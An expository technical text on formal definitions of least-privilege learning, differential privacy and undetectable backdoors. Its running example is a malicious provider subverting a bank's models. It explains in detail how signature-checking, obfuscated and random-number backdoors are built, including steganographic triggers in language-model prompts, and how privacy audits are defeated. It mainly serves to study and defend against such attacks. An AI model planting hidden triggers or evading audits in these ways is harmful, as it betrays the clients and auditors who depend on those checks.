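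Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024), in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, gave the first formal definition, though for a different kind of leak. Suppose that a loan applicant's phone doesn't send the application $X$ to the bank, but a processed version $Z$, such as the values in a late layer of a neural network. The bank wants to use $Z$ to predict a label $Y$, say whether the applicant will repay. The applicant doesn't want $Z$ to reveal any other attribute $A$, such as religion. The definition measures how much $Z$ helps someone who tries to guess $A$:

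$$I_\infty(A;Z) = \log_2 \frac{\Pr[\text{best guess of } A \text{ from } Z \text{ is right}]}{\Pr[\text{best guess of } A \text{ without } Z \text{ is right}]} .$$

One could require this gain to be at most some small $\gamma$ for every attribute other than $Y$. But an attribute that almost coincides with $Y$ would break the rule whenever $Z$ was useful. Besides, anyone who wants a loan decision has to accept that the bank learns $Y$ and whatever follows from it. Stadler and colleagues therefore compare two guessers who both know $Y$. The representation satisfies the least-privilege principle with parameter $\gamma$ if, for every attribute $A$,

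$$\frac{\Pr[\text{best guess of } A \text{ from } Z \text{ and } Y \text{ is right}]}{\Pr[\text{best guess of } A \text{ from } Y \text{ is right}]} \le 2^{\gamma} .$$

The theorem assumes that no application determines the label with certainty, so every value of $Y$ has nonzero probability for every $X$. Then, if $Z$ satisfies the principle with parameter $\gamma$, its gain in predicting $Y$ is at most $\gamma$.

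1. The largest gain over all attributes has a closed form, known as maximal leakage. For a guesser who knows $Y$, it is
$$\mathcal{L}(X \to Z \mid Y) = \log_2 \max_y \sum_z \max_{x \text{ possible given } y} \Pr[Z=z \mid X=x] .$$
2. By assumption, knowing $y$ doesn't rule out any $x$. The inner maximum therefore runs over all applications, and the expression equals $\mathcal{L}(X \to Z)$, the leakage to someone who doesn't know $Y$.
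3. $Z$ depends on $Y$ only through $X$, so it can't reveal more about $Y$ than about $X$. Hence $I_\infty(Y;Z) \le \mathcal{L}(X \to Z) \le \gamma$.

If half of all applicants repay and the bank can predict repayment from $Z$ with 80 per cent accuracy, its gain is $\log_2(0.8/0.5)$, or about 0.68. Then for some attribute, seeing $Z$ must make a guesser at least 1.6 times as likely to guess it correctly, even if the guesser already knows whether the applicant repaid.

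The attribute that leaks may be an artificial one that nobody cares about, since the theorem covers every function of the application, including random ones. The experiments are more worrying because they found leaks of real attributes. Stadler and colleagues took 12 attributes of face photographs and used each in turn as the task. For every task, at least one other attribute leaked by more than the task gained. For instance, a network trained to detect smiles helped to reveal whether the person was white. When they trained networks to hide the worst-affected attribute, another one leaked instead. The theorem does depend on its assumption about labels, because if the application determines the label exactly, the phone can send only the label and achieve $\gamma = 0$. Limiting the definition to attributes that an efficient algorithm could identify might also weaken the trade-off.

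All of this concerns what a representation reveals about the input someone submits, but Song and colleagues were worried about the training set. A model can leak its training data while revealing very little about each input. Each answer from the face classifier is a single bit, so it reveals at most one bit about the submitted photograph, yet 170,000 answers revealed 17 photographs from the training data. We could try to adapt the definition by replacing $X$ with the dataset and $Z$ with the model, but it is unclear what should replace $Y$, the part that the model is supposed to reveal. An honestly trained model is one candidate, but it also leaks data accidentally, and the bank may not have one.

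Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, use the name for something else again. In their least-privilege language models, privilege is the amount of internal computation that a request can reach. The operator chooses a setting $g(x)$ for each request $x$, and the system replaces the model's weight matrices with simpler ones whose rank (the number of independent components) is at most $g(x)$. The aim is to

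$$\text{minimise } \mathbb{E}[g(x)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[\text{task score}] \ge u_0 ,$$

that is, to use as little of the model as possible while keeping performance at a chosen level $u_0$. In one experiment they suppressed a small model's knowledge of chemistry while largely preserving other subjects. The full weights stay as they were, so this wouldn't stop a provider who obtains them from reading hidden data. Rauba and colleagues themselves warn that users might recover suppressed abilities through clever prompts or further training, and that the method is no guarantee of safety on its own.

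### What differential privacy limits

Differential privacy does apply to the training set. A training algorithm is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one record and any set $E$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[\mathrm{Train}(S) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[\mathrm{Train}(S') \in E] + \delta .$$

Suppose $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0$, and the bank tosses a coin to decide whether to train on $S$ or $S'$. Someone who studies the model can correctly guess which dataset was used with probability at most $e/(1+e)$, or about 73 per cent. This holds even if that person knows every other record, has unlimited computing power and wrote the training code. The definition doesn't depend on the provider's intentions or keys, so it covers deliberate leaks through covert channels as well as accidental ones.

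We can work out how much such a channel could carry. Take $\delta = 0$ and a dataset of $n$ records. Any dataset of that size can be turned into any other by changing one record at a time, and each change alters the probability of a given model by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. All $n$ changes together alter it by at most $e^{n\varepsilon}$. Putting the dataset and the model into the formula for maximal leakage, with $S_0$ as any fixed dataset, gives

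$$\log_2 \sum_m \max_S \Pr[\mathrm{Train}(S)=m] \;\le\; \log_2 \sum_m e^{n\varepsilon}\Pr[\mathrm{Train}(S_0)=m] \;=\; n\varepsilon \log_2 e \;\approx\; 1.44\,n\varepsilon \text{ bits}.$$

For the 57,000 face photographs and $\varepsilon = 1$, the model could carry at most about 82,000 bits, less than half of what the attack on the face classifier sent. Someone who knew all but one of the photographs could learn at most 1.44 bits about the remaining one from the model, while a recognisable face took 10,000 bits.

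Differential privacy protects individual records, and the client has to decide what counts as a record. The face dataset had over 100 training photographs per person on average, so protecting each photograph gives each person a far weaker guarantee. Facts about the dataset as a whole get little protection. With 100,000 loan records and $\varepsilon = 1$, the bound is 144,000 bits, which leaves plenty of room for the bank's refusal rates in every postcode. Differential privacy doesn't formalise least privilege, because its definition takes no account of what the task needs, so a private model may still carry business secrets unrelated to its task.

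A malicious provider can also exploit a positive $\delta$, which honest designers treat as a small chance that the guarantee fails. An algorithm that publishes each record with probability $\delta$, and otherwise ignores the data, satisfies differential privacy with $\varepsilon = 0$. With a million records and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, it would publish about ten of them. A client who expects malice should therefore insist on a $\delta$ far below $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of records.

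The definition must also cover every step from the raw records to the published weights. Suppose the bank uses a trusted private training routine, but Snoogle's code prepares the data and adds the synthetic inputs. The routine protects each synthetic input as a separate record. Because one face determines the labels of 10,000 of them, the guarantee for that face weakens from $\varepsilon$ to $10{,}000\,\varepsilon$, which offers no meaningful protection. The guarantee also doesn't cover code that writes data into the weights after private training.

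### When the provider supplies the private code

Snoogle could offer the bank a program and claim that it is differentially private. The bank can't check this claim by looking at the model, because differential privacy is a property of the whole distribution of models that the algorithm might produce. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) points out that a company may prefer to claim privacy without providing it, because privacy usually makes models less accurate.

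Audits can catch some false claims of differential privacy. An auditor trains many models, some with a particular record and some without, and tries to tell which are which. If the claim is true and $\delta$ is negligible, the rate of correct detections can't exceed $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the rate of false alarms. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022) used this approach on an open-source program that claimed $\varepsilon = 0.21$, and showed with near certainty that the claim was false. Passing an audit proves much less than failing one. *Reproducibility in Learning* (2022) cites results showing that black-box verification is infeasible in general, and that even with a full description of the algorithm, the problem belongs to a class that nobody expects to be efficiently solvable.

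*Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (Bell, Thudi and colleagues, 2025) shows that a malicious provider can defeat black-box audits. If secure digital signatures exist, every differentially private training algorithm has a counterpart that violates privacy to any chosen degree, and no efficient auditor can tell the two apart by submitting datasets and examining the resulting models. The subverted program checks a fixed part of the dataset for a valid signature. If it finds one, it trains with a method that provides no privacy. Otherwise, it runs the original algorithm. Auditors can't forge a signature, so they only see models trained by the original algorithm.

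To use this against the bank, Snoogle would have to get a signed record into the bank's data, perhaps through an accomplice who applies for a loan. Bell and colleagues also describe a prediction service that returns the training dataset to anyone whose query includes a valid signature. Both tricks work only against auditors who can't read the code, because those who can read it could find the signature check.

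*GPM* (Sun and He, 2025) breaks the privacy guarantee with code that never accesses the data. Private algorithms commonly add random Gaussian noise to their results, and private training does so at each step. The attacker replaces this noise with noise that clusters in thin parallel layers, like a stack of pancakes, at right angles to a secret direction. For anyone who doesn't know the direction, telling this noise from Gaussian noise is as hard as certain problems that cryptographers believe are intractable. Someone who knows the direction can tell which of two candidate datasets was used by subtracting each one's true result from the published result and checking which remainder lies on a layer. In the settings that Sun and He plotted, the true $\varepsilon$ was at least 10,000.

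The subverted algorithm still protects privacy against any efficient observer who lacks the key, but it gives no useful protection against the attacker, who has it. It would count as private under a definition that covered only efficient observers without the key. It fails the standard definition, which also covers observers who have the key. One repair is for the client to rotate the noise to a new random direction, using a different source of random numbers.

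The bank could instead demand a cryptographic proof that training followed agreed privacy-preserving code, or it could run untrusted code inside a trusted program that protects privacy whatever the code does. Linder, Raskhodnikova and colleagues (2025) construct such programs, called privacy wrappers, in *Privately Evaluating Untrusted Black-Box Functions*. The wrapper runs the untrusted function on the dataset and on versions of it with up to $\lambda$ people removed, then returns an approximate result or no answer. Its accuracy depends on how much the function's output changes when people are removed, but the privacy guarantee holds for every function, including one written to leak data.

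The bank needs this kind of guarantee, but so far it covers only functions that return a single number, and a model has many weights. The number of times the function must be run can also grow like $n^{\lambda}$, and stronger privacy requires a larger $\lambda$. There are about five billion ways to remove two people from a dataset of 100,000, and if the function trains a model, each one requires a separate training run.

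## What it means for a backdoor to be undetectable

A company that sells trained models may want to plant a backdoor in them as a watermark. If a customer resells a model without permission, the company can prove ownership by showing that the model gives certain wrong answers that only the company knew about. *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018) gave an early formal definition of backdooring for this purpose.

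Let $f(x)$ be the label that a person would give to input $x$, and let $\bar{D}$ be the set of inputs that have such a label. A backdoor is a set $T$ of inputs with a wrong label $T_L(x) \ne f(x)$ for each. A model $\tilde{M}$ contains the backdoor if

$$\Pr_{x \in \bar{D}\setminus T}\big[\tilde{M}(x) \ne f(x)\big] \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr_{x \in T}\big[\tilde{M}(x) \ne T_L(x)\big] \le \varepsilon ,$$

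so it is nearly always right outside $T$ and nearly always wrong in the chosen way inside it. Thieves will try to remove the mark, so Adi and colleagues also define strong backdoors. Two randomly generated trigger sets must almost never overlap, and removing a backdoor must be about as hard as training a new model. More precisely, anyone who can remove it in time $t$ without losing accuracy must be able to produce an equally accurate model in time $t$ from any starting model at all.

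This definition doesn't fit Snoogle, which wants to flip the decision on any application a customer brings, because $T$ is a list fixed in advance. The definition also doesn't require $\tilde{M}$ to resemble an honest model. A program that stores $T$ and its wrong labels in a lookup table would satisfy both inequalities, but anyone who read the code would find the table.

### Undetectable compared with what

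Goldwasser and colleagues replaced the list with an algorithm. Their backdoor consists of two efficient algorithms, Backdoor and Activate, and a set $B$ of inputs called the backdoor set:

$$(\tilde{M}, k) \leftarrow \mathrm{Backdoor}^{\mathcal{D}}(1^\lambda), \qquad x' = \mathrm{Activate}(x; k).$$

Backdoor is the subverted training algorithm. It draws labelled records from $\mathcal{D}$ and returns a model and a backdoor key. The security parameter $\lambda$ sets the length of keys and signatures, and "efficient" means polynomial in $\lambda$. If the model answers 1 for "approve" and $-1$ for "refuse", the two algorithms must satisfy

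$$\|x' - x\| \le \gamma \;\text{ for every } x, \qquad \tilde{M}(x') = -\tilde{M}(x) \;\text{ for every } x \in B .$$

The bound $\gamma$ limits how much the altered application can differ from the real one. The set $B$ contains the applications on which the backdoor is certain to work, which ideally for Snoogle is all of them. For models that return a score between $-1$ and 1, Activate also takes a target of $-1$ or 1, and the score on $x'$ must be within $\beta$ of that target.

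So far nothing requires secrecy. The backdoor is undetectable with respect to a named honest algorithm, Train, if for every distribution $\mathcal{D}$ the models from $\mathrm{Backdoor}^{\mathcal{D}}$ and $\mathrm{Train}^{\mathcal{D}}$ are computationally indistinguishable. Black-box undetectability requires this only against every black-box auditor $A$:

$$\big|\Pr[A^{M}(1^\lambda)=1] - \Pr[A^{\tilde{M}}(1^\lambda)=1]\big| \le \mathrm{negl}(\lambda).$$

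White-box undetectability extends the requirement to auditors who can inspect the model's weights and architecture. Goldwasser and colleagues also define a weaker version for auditors who see only summary statistics, such as the average loss.

The definition covers every efficient test, including measuring accuracy, so it doesn't need a separate clause about accuracy. If Train produces accurate models, an undetectable Backdoor must do so too, and activated inputs must be extremely rare among ordinary ones.

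The auditor in this definition sees only one model, but 500 clients of Snoogle might compare theirs. If each model has its own key and the auditor can draw records and run both algorithms, a standard argument shows that seeing $q$ models multiplies the auditor's advantage by at most $q$, so a negligible advantage stays negligible. The definition does not guarantee this if Snoogle uses the same key for every client.

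### A backdoor made from a digital signature

Goldwasser and colleagues start with a simple construction in which Snoogle divides the input values into $\lambda$ groups and picks a secret string $v$ of $\lambda$ random bits. For each group, a small added circuit checks whether the number of non-negative values is odd or even. If all $\lambda$ results match $v$, the model outputs the sign of one designated input value; otherwise it answers as before. Snoogle can make any input match and choose the output by flipping at most one sign per group, plus the sign of the designated value.

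Any given input matches a random $v$ with probability $2^{-\lambda}$, so an auditor who makes $q$ queries finds a match with probability at most $q \cdot 2^{-\lambda}$. This backdoor is therefore black-box undetectable, without assuming that any problem is computationally hard. However, a single activated input reveals $v$ to anyone who knows the method, so a customer who bought one altered application could make more and sell them.

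Digital signatures remove this weakness. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, if strongly unforgeable signature schemes exist, every training algorithm has a backdoor that is black-box undetectable and non-replicable. "Strongly unforgeable" means that an adversary can't even find a second signature for a message that already has one. Snoogle trains an honest model $M$, generates a signing key $sk$ and a verification key $vk$, and treats each input as three parts, $x = (w, y, \sigma)$, where $y$ is a single bit. It then delivers

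$$\tilde{M}(w,y,\sigma) = \begin{cases} (-1)^y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } (w,y) \text{ under } vk,\\ M(w,y,\sigma) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The backdoor key is $sk$. To activate an input, Snoogle leaves $w$ alone, sets $y$ to the decision it wants, and overwrites $\sigma$ with a signature of $(w,y)$. If signatures are $\lambda$ bits long, at most $\lambda+1$ bits change. Snoogle can add this mechanism without the training data or any further training.

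An auditor who could detect the backdoor by queries would have to forge a signature:

1. $M$ and $\tilde{M}$ give different answers only on inputs that contain a valid signature.
2. Suppose an auditor tells them apart with advantage $\alpha$. Until the auditor submits a validly signed input, both models answer identically, so the auditor must submit one with probability at least $\alpha$.
3. Someone who knows only $vk$ could train $M$, build $\tilde{M}$, run the auditor on it and pick out the signed query. That person would have forged a signature with probability at least $\alpha$, so $\alpha$ must be negligible.

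The same reasoning shows that the backdoor does not change accuracy. If ordinary loan applications contained valid signatures with more than negligible probability, anyone could forge signatures by collecting applications.

The theorem requires inputs large enough to hold a signature, and those in the loan example are too small. A common type of signature has 512 bits, while small changes to an age, an income and a loan amount can carry perhaps a few dozen. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has plenty of room, since it contains 150,528 numbers and a signature would alter the last bit of at most 512 of them. Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, built such a backdoor for image classifiers and used the same kind of circuit to watermark models.

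Vaikuntanathan and colleagues point out that a white-box auditor can find the backdoor by inspecting the verification circuit, which sits beside the original network. Goldwasser and colleagues show that with certain signature schemes the circuit fits into a network only four layers deep. That would make it less conspicuous, but they don't prove that the shallow depth hides it.

Snoogle might try to avoid a separate circuit by training the network on examples labelled according to a secret rule, so that the check spreads through the ordinary weights. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that if training can install a rule from labelled examples, anyone with as many labelled examples from the same distribution can run the same training and recover the rule about equally well. Poisoned labels can't install a rule that is too hard to learn from examples.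 In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, both attacker and defender learned a rule based on one secret position in the input. When the rule relied on a hard cryptographic problem, neither did better than chance.

Kaneko's defender needs representative examples of activated inputs, which may be unavailable until after an attack. Even with those examples, recovering the rule only lets the defender recognise and block activated inputs. If the rule were a signature check, the defender still could not create new ones. But a provider who wants a rule that nobody can recover from examples has to plant it another way, such as by writing it into the weights or tampering with the random numbers.

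### Whether one activated input helps to make another

Non-replicability means that activated inputs don't help anyone without the key to make more. Goldwasser and colleagues define it by comparing two efficient attackers who both have the backdoored model. The first can also submit inputs of its choice to Activate and see the results. Each tries to produce a pair of inputs $(x^*, \tilde{x}^*)$ that are at most $\gamma$ apart but receive different decisions. The backdoor is non-replicable if for every attacker of the first kind there is one of the second kind such that

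$$p_{\text{with examples}} - p_{\text{without examples}} \le \mathrm{negl}(\lambda),$$

where each $p$ is the attacker's probability of success.

It would be simpler to require that nobody without the key can find such a pair, but honest models often have them too. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues give a geometric argument for this. Suppose that inputs are random strings of $d$ bits and that a classifier is wrong on a fraction $\mu$ of them. The fraction of inputs that lie more than $b$ bit flips away from every error is at most

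$$\frac{e^{-b^2/d}}{\mu} .$$

With $d = 10{,}000$, $\mu = 0.01$ and $b = 300$, this is about 1.2 per cent. Nearly 99 per cent of inputs therefore lie within 300 flips of an error, even though the classifier is 99 per cent accurate and nobody has tampered with it. A definition requiring that outsiders be unable to find any such pair could fail because of flaws in the honest model. The comparison measures only what the activated inputs add.

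The lecture notes by Vaikuntanathan and colleagues use the simpler requirement. That requirement makes sense if Train produces models without adversarial examples, but it gives the attacker no activated inputs to study, so it doesn't address the customer who buys one and tries to copy it. In the random-string example above, if an obfuscated program hid $v$ completely, the model alone might be useless to an outsider, but one activated input would still reveal $v$.

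The comparative definition has to specify what counts as a new pair. Otherwise the first attacker could match an activated input it has received with a slightly different neighbour. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore require that $\tilde{x}^*$ not be one of the received inputs. As written, this rule still lets the attacker ask for the activated version of $x$ and return the two in reverse order, with the activated input as $x^*$ and the original as $\tilde{x}^*$. The original is not a received input, so this counts as a success, and no backdoor in an otherwise robust model could satisfy the definition. Excluding received inputs from both positions fixes this.

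With that change, the proof for the signature backdoor can treat any valid signature in the attacker's pair of inputs as a forgery, because the attacker may not reuse inputs it received. Both inputs are therefore unsigned, and $\tilde{M}$ gives the same outputs on them as $M$. An attacker without access to Activate can find the same kind of pair by replacing Snoogle's verification key in the model with one of its own. It then runs the first attacker on the altered model and answers that attacker's requests with the matching signing key. The resulting pair also works on Snoogle's model, because it doesn't depend on either key.

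The signature must cover all the rest of the input, $w$. In Ngo and colleagues' image attack, it covers only a text the attacker chose and the image's correct label. Someone who obtains one activated image could copy the hidden text, label and signature into another image, and the verifier would accept them. In Goldwasser and colleagues' construction, the copied signature would be invalid because $w$ had changed.

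### Certificates of robustness

Suppose the bank asks for a robust classifier, meaning that no change to an input smaller than $\gamma$ can flip the decision, and that Train always returns one. Suppose also that Snoogle has a backdoor that is undetectable with respect to this Train and works on every input. Then every input to Snoogle's model has an adversarial example, yet no efficient auditor can tell the model from a robust one.

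Let $C$ be any efficient procedure that examines a model and either certifies it as robust or rejects it. Undetectability implies

$$\big|\Pr[C \text{ certifies } M] - \Pr[C \text{ certifies } \tilde{M}]\big| \le \mathrm{negl}(\lambda).$$

If $C$ certifies 99 per cent of the honest models, it also certifies about 99 per cent of the backdoored ones, so a $C$ that never certifies a backdoored model must reject almost all the honest ones, even though they are perfectly robust. Since the signature backdoor works for every Train, this limit applies to any certificate based on queries alone. To defeat certificates based on the weights, Snoogle needs a white-box undetectable backdoor.

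Goldwasser and colleagues call this a significant roadblock to certifying robustness. Conversely, if Train produces models whose robustness anyone can efficiently verify from the weights, then no backdoor within that distance can be white-box undetectable with respect to Train, because the backdoored model would fail the check. A bank could therefore gain some protection by insisting on such an algorithm, if one exists that is accurate enough for its purposes. It could also smooth the model's answers by adding noise to the inputs, which doesn't require finding the backdoor.

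### Hiding the circuit by obfuscation

Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor for a natural training algorithm could be both white-box undetectable and non-replicable. Obfuscation, which makes a program's code unintelligible without changing its behavior, might hide the signature circuit. A precise version, called indistinguishability obfuscation, guarantees that if two programs have the same size and give the same output on every input, no efficient test can tell their obfuscated versions apart. Goldwasser and colleagues thought this guarantee too weak. It doesn't directly cover $M$ and $\tilde{M}$, which give different answers on signed inputs.

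*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) shows how to hide a backdoor using obfuscation, assuming that honest providers obfuscate their models too. An honest provider trains a network, converts it into a circuit of logic gates, obfuscates the circuit and converts the result back into a network. Snoogle does the same but adds a backdoor to the circuit before obfuscating it.

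The backdoor uses a secure generator $G$ that stretches a seed of $\lambda$ bits to $2\lambda$ bits. Snoogle picks a secret seed $s^*$ and stores only $z = G(s^*)$ in the circuit. The circuit reads a seed $s$ and a signature from the low-order bits of the input, and gives Snoogle's chosen answer if $G(s) = z$ and the signature is valid. The reason why nobody can detect this is that the circuit is hard to distinguish from one in which the backdoor can never open:

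1. Replace $z$ with $2\lambda$ truly random bits. If $G$ is secure, no efficient auditor notices.
2. $G$ has at most $2^\lambda$ outputs among $2^{2\lambda}$ possible strings, so the random $z$ is one of them with probability at most $2^{-\lambda}$. Otherwise no seed passes the test, and no input opens the backdoor.
3. The circuit now computes the same function as the clean one. If the honest provider pads the clean circuit to the same size, obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable.

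This backdoor is also non-replicable, because each activated input needs a signature on its own high-order bits. The seed $s^*$ alone wouldn't achieve this, since it is the same in every activated input. Kalavasis and colleagues say that obfuscation is essential here because an inspector could otherwise see the secret signing key. This seems to be a mistake, since the circuit they describe contains only the public verification key. The signature prevents copying even without obfuscation, which is needed to hide the existence of the backdoor. For real-valued inputs, non-replicability also requires treating inputs as identical if they agree to the precision the circuit uses. Otherwise, adding a trillionth to a received input would count as making a new one.

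The result answers the open question only for obfuscated models. Bogdanov and colleagues object that even the honest models must then contain obfuscated circuits, which makes them contrived, and that this kind of obfuscation is far from practical. Kalavasis and colleagues had already argued that companies have good reasons to obfuscate their models, such as protecting trade secrets and training data. But a bank that expected an ordinary network would immediately notice the difference. Goldwasser and colleagues made the same point about an earlier attack by Moitra, Mossel and Sandon, whose obfuscated models don't resemble the output of any natural training algorithm. The bank can avoid the attack by refusing obfuscated models, but inspecting the weights will not protect it if it accepts them.

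The choice of honest reference also matters in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, by Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026). Their attacker takes an existing image classifier, adds a faint pattern to some of its weights and covers the pattern with random noise. They prove, under a standard hardness assumption, that no efficient auditor can reliably tell the result from the same classifier with noise alone. They justify this reference by arguing that the noisy classifier gives the same answers as the original and is therefore clean, so a sound detector shouldn't reject it. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) object that training doesn't naturally produce noisy weights. An auditor could reject every model with such noise, but would then also reject harmless ones.

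In experiments on a standard set of small photographs, the backdoor of Choudhary and colleagues worked more than 93 per cent of the time, but accuracy fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. If the noisy reference gives the same answers as the original, an auditor who knows the original's accuracy could use a drop of that size to tell the backdoored model from the reference. Eggen and colleagues plant their own backdoor in modern image networks without adding noise, but they only conjecture that it is undetectable. Nobody has a formula for the distribution of weights that ordinary training produces, so it is hard to prove that another distribution resembles it.

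### Backdoors in language models

A prompt to a language model consists of words, which have no low-order digits to alter. Kalavasis and colleagues therefore use steganography, the practice of hiding one message inside another. They assume a function $\sigma$ that takes a prompt $t$ and a secret bit string $m$ and returns an altered prompt from which $\sigma^{-1}$ recovers $m$. For example, each chosen word could carry one bit, spelled correctly for 0 and with a common typo for 1. A 128-bit seed would then need 128 such words.

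Their definition involves an honest model $f$, a malicious model $\hat{f}$ and a condition $E$ on the hidden message. The delivered model $\tilde{f}$ is backdoored if

$$\tilde{f}(t) \approx \begin{cases} \hat{f}(t) & \text{if } E(\sigma^{-1}(t)) = 1,\\ f(t) & \text{if } E(\sigma^{-1}(t)) = 0 .\end{cases}$$

This allows much more than flipping a decision, since $\hat{f}$ can be any language model. However, the definition no longer includes the distance bound $\gamma$. Kalavasis and colleagues intend the altered prompt to keep its apparent meaning, but formally they require only that $\sigma^{-1}$ recover the hidden message, so a function that replaced the whole prompt with the secret bits would satisfy the definition.

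Kalavasis and colleagues prove that, if indistinguishability obfuscation and a suitable $\sigma$ exist, such a backdoor can be white-box undetectable relative to honestly obfuscated language models. The honest circuit needs more padding here, because it must be as large as the backdoored circuit, which contains two models. The theorem doesn't provide non-replicability, which they leave to future work. The hidden message is always the same seed, so anyone who sees one activated prompt and knows $\sigma$ can extract the seed and hide it in another prompt. To prevent this, a signature would have to cover the meaning of the prompt, and it is unclear which part of a text plays the role of the high-order bits.

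Draguns and co-authors (2024) built a different kind of backdoor for transformers, the usual architecture of language models. According to Eggen and colleagues, no efficient adversary can trigger it, even with white-box access, but it is not fully white-box undetectable. A backdoor is called unelicitable if nobody can trigger it without the key. The signature backdoor is also unelicitable, because even someone with the weights can't find an input on which $\tilde{M}$ differs from $M$. An auditor who tests inputs for bad behaviour won't find either backdoor, but one who reads the weights may notice the mechanism and refuse the model. By contrast, an auditor of a model with an undetectable backdoor may find an input that flips a decision but be unable to tell whether someone planted the flaw, because honestly trained models have such flaws too.

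## Tampering only with the random numbers

Suppose the bank writes the training code itself, fixes the data, and gets convincing proof that Snoogle ran that code on that data. Snoogle then controls only the random numbers. This training would count as honest under a definition of security that required only that the provider run the right program.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that an attacker who controls only the random numbers can plant a white-box undetectable backdoor in one well-known type of model. Their proof avoids the problem of choosing an honest reference, because the honest algorithm draws its first-layer weights from a known distribution and never changes them. The attack leaves the rest of the code unchanged, so in principle the author of a random number library could use it against a bank that trains its own models, just as a saboteur can use a backdoored generator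 against encryption.

### Flipping every feature at once

The model uses random Fourier features, a method that Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht published in 2007. It is a network with one hidden layer of $m$ units:

$$M(x) = \mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\langle g, x\rangle$ means multiplying matching entries of the lists $g$ and $x$ and adding the results. Each $g_i$ contains one random weight per input value, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and each $b_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1. Training fits only the output weights $w_i$ and can use any method for learning a linear rule. With enough units, the network closely approximates a classical technique that bases each prediction on the new input's distance from the training examples.

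Snoogle picks a secret vector $k$, the backdoor key, and draws each $g_i$ from the same normal distribution, but on the condition that $\langle g_i, k\rangle$ lies very close to a half-integer such as 0.5 or 3.5. The simplest way is to draw ordinary weights and throw them away until some fit, the same trick as redrawing ciphertexts to leak a key. To activate an input, Snoogle adds the key to it, so $x' = x + k$. Write $\langle g, k\rangle = j + \tfrac12 + \eta$, where $j$ is a whole number and $\eta$ is tiny. Then

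$$\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g, x+k\rangle + b)\big) = \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g, x\rangle + b + \eta) + (2j+1)\pi\big) = -\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g, x\rangle + b + \eta)\big),$$

because a cosine changes sign when its argument moves by an odd multiple of $\pi$. Every feature changes sign, so the weighted sum does too, and the decision flips.

In a small example, the input has two values, $x = (0.5, -0.5)$, with $b = 0.9$ and $k = (2, 2)$. One feature behaves as follows for three choices of $g$.

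| Weights $g$ | $\langle g, k\rangle$ | Feature at $x$ | Feature at $x + k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.80, 0.46) | 2.52 | 0.905 | −0.844 |
| (0.80, 0.70) | 3.00 | 0.951 | 0.951 |
| (0.80, 0.56) | 2.72 | 0.992 | −0.063 |

Snoogle would keep weights like (0.80, 0.46), for which adding $k$ to the input nearly reverses the feature. Adding $k$ leaves the feature unchanged when $\langle g, k\rangle$ is a whole number, as it is for (0.80, 0.70). Vaikuntanathan and colleagues use weights of this second kind to build a different backdoor, in which two inputs that are far apart get the same features and so the same decision. In an honest network, $\langle g, k\rangle$ can take any value, so adding $k$ scrambles the features without reversing them.

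The reversal is only approximate. If the squares of the output weights add up to 1 and every $|\eta|$ is at most $\tau$, the errors change the weighted sum by at most $2\pi\tau\sqrt{m}$. The decision is certain to flip only if the original sum was larger than that. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore assume that no valid input lies extremely close to the boundary between approval and refusal. This assumption barely limits the attacker, since standard techniques for finding adversarial examples can flip the decision on an input that does lie that close.

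The proof holds for any method of fitting the output weights, including methods that certify robustness for linear rules. Such a certificate covers only small changes to the features, but the key reverses the sign of every feature.

### What a detector would have to solve

Snoogle's weight vectors lie close to parallel layers perpendicular to $k$, like the pancake-shaped noise that Sun and He used to break differential privacy. The distance between layers is 1 divided by the length of $k$. If $k$ has length 20, the layers are 0.05 apart, and about 120 of them fit between −3 and 3, where nearly all of a normal distribution lies. Anyone who knows $k$ can project the weights onto it and see the gaps. In other directions the layers blur together. The variance along $k$ is still about 1, as it should be, so tests that look for a direction with unusual variance don't detect the layers.

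This distribution comes from a problem called continuous learning with errors (CLWE), which Joan Bruna, Oded Regev and two co-authors introduced. A CLWE sample is a pair $(y, z)$ with

$$y \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I_d), \qquad z = \langle y, k\rangle + e \pmod 1, \qquad e \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

"Mod 1" means keeping only the fractional part, $e$ is a small error, and $k$ is a vector with a random direction and length at least $2\sqrt d$. The task is to distinguish these pairs from pairs in which $z$ is a uniformly random number unrelated to $y$. The original discrete problem, learning with errors (LWE), hides a secret in linear equations modulo a whole number, with a small error in each. Without the errors, ordinary algebra would recover the secret.

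CLWE is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, consisting of all the whole-number combinations of some basis vectors. One such problem is to decide whether the shortest nonzero vector in the grid is below some length or at least a certain factor longer. Goldwasser and colleagues show that an auditor who could detect the backdoor could also solve a problem of this kind:

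1. Suppose an efficient auditor can tell Snoogle's models from honest ones.
2. Take a batch of vectors that are either all normal or all layered. Use them as the $g_i$, add random $b_i$, fit the output weights on the real data and hand over the model. Normal vectors give exactly an honest model, and layered vectors exactly a backdoored one, so the auditor's verdict tells us which vectors we had.
3. Given CLWE samples, keep only those with $z$ near $\tfrac12$. If $z$ depends on $k$, the remaining $y$ are layered. If $z$ is unrelated, they are normal. The auditor can therefore solve CLWE.
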